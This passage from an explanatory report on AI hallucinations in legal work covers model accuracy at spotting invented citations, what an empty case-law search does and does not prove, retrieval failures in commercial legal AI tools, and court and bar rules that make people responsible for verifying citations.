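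The most difficult claims were "phantom citations", which describe the decision as discussing a relevant precedent that it never mentions. Models classified 72 per cent of these correctly on average, with a range from 24 per cent for Llama to 95 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. No sentence in the decision disproves such a claim, so a model has to detect that none supports it, which is easy to miss when the precedent fits the subject.

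A few of the recorded errors are debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the section number of the traffic law, so the expected answer was that the decision did not mention this. Many models marked the claim as supported, presumably because they knew what the section covers, and a lawyer might well have done the same. The rule is strict because a model that fills gaps from memory can also fill them with something false.

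Only eight of the 3,396 claims produced errors from all seven models. Comparing several models' answers might therefore catch many errors, which is the idea behind Demir's agreement gate.

### What an empty search proves

Looking up a named case is a very different task from searching for any case that supports a proposition, even in the same database. A complete citation specifies exactly where the decision should be. If the lookup finds nothing, the main explanations other than fabrication are a typing error and a gap in the database.

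The size of that gap depends on the kind of citation. Liu and colleagues collected 27,949 different citations from real appeal briefs, and CourtListener could not find 2,854 of them, or about 10 per cent. Most of the missing citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers, so a failed lookup is much weaker evidence of fabrication for a citation that starts "2006 WL" than for one to the Federal Reporter.

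A person searching for support has no reference to look up and must rely on a query. The search finds a suitable existing case only if the database contains it and the query retrieves it. If *c* is the chance that the database contains the case, and *q* is the chance that the query retrieves it when it is there, then the chance of finding the case is *s* = *c* × *q*. This is the *s* to use in the earlier formula for empty searches.

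The table starts from an even chance that a suitable case exists. The percentages are invented.

| Search | *c* | *q* | Chance that a case exists after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search for support | 90% | 40% | 39% |
| Same query, complete database | 100% | 40% | 38% |
| Better query, same database | 90% | 80% | 22% |

Improving the query helps a great deal here, and filling every gap in the database adds little. A lawyer can use Westlaw to determine whether "Varghese" exists, but cannot establish from Westlaw alone that no court has ever paused the Montreal Convention's deadline for a bankrupt airline.

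Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, and it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a similar phrase with an unrelated meaning. They also asked Ask Practical Law AI whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. It retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on the law of negligence. If a tool searched this way and then reported that it had found no precedent, the report would be true but would be almost no evidence that none existed.

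Whether an example exists sometimes depends on what the user would count as one. When Afane and colleagues looked for states that pay unemployment benefits to people starting businesses, they found five that the government's attorneys had missed. One was Minnesota, whose programme, CLIMB, serves the same purpose under a different name. A search for the usual name would miss it, and a strict reader might not count it. Case law has the same problem, because a court can adopt a rule without using the words that a lawyer later searches for.

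Because Lexis+ AI had low recall in the survey, its omissions were weak evidence that a state had no law. According to the answer key, roughly 40 to 45 per cent of the states it did not list as having a law did have one. A lawyer could still use the tool to find some of the laws quickly.

An empty search is more informative if many suitable cases should exist. Suppose a search has a 36 per cent chance of finding any one suitable case, as in the first row of the table. If five such cases exist and the chances are independent, it will find at least one of them about 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.64⁵). Finding nothing is then good evidence that the rule is not common. Assuming independence overstates the search's chance of success, though, because a badly worded query is likely to miss all five cases.

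A useful report of a search with no results would give the database, search terms, courts and dates, so that another lawyer can try different words. A lawyer would need to run several differently worded searches and read the closest results before claiming that no precedent exists, because a relevant holding may appear in a case about something else.

### Rules that make people responsible for checking

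Courts and bar associations have mostly responded by assigning the checking to people. Demir, writing in October 2026, describes one measure then in force and two proposals. Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court requires courts to adopt policies on using generative AI that address hallucinated output. The State Bar of California has proposed amending its rule on honesty towards courts to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing thereby represents that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

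The California court rule covers courts' own use of AI, which matters because judges have also issued rulings with invented cases. The State Bar's amendment would bind lawyers, but most recorded incidents involve people without a lawyer. The Texas wording would also cover them, since they sign their own filings.

Both proposals cover more than whether a case exists. The Texas proposal names quotations and holdings, and the word "accurate" in the California proposal could include them. Lawyers can confirm that a case exists with a quick lookup, but to confirm its holding they have to read it. None of the automated checkers tested so far could safely do that reading for them, and even GPT-5 missed about one in six misrepresented holdings.

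People without lawyers have a harder time complying. Commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a single search, and the federal courts' own system charges by the page. Liu and colleagues want courts to provide free access to official versions of decisions, and to use their guides for people who represent themselves to explain the risk of hallucination. Canada is closer to free access. An Ontario tribunal said in 2025 that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". However, CanLII does not allow automated agents to search it, so a person still has to look up the case.
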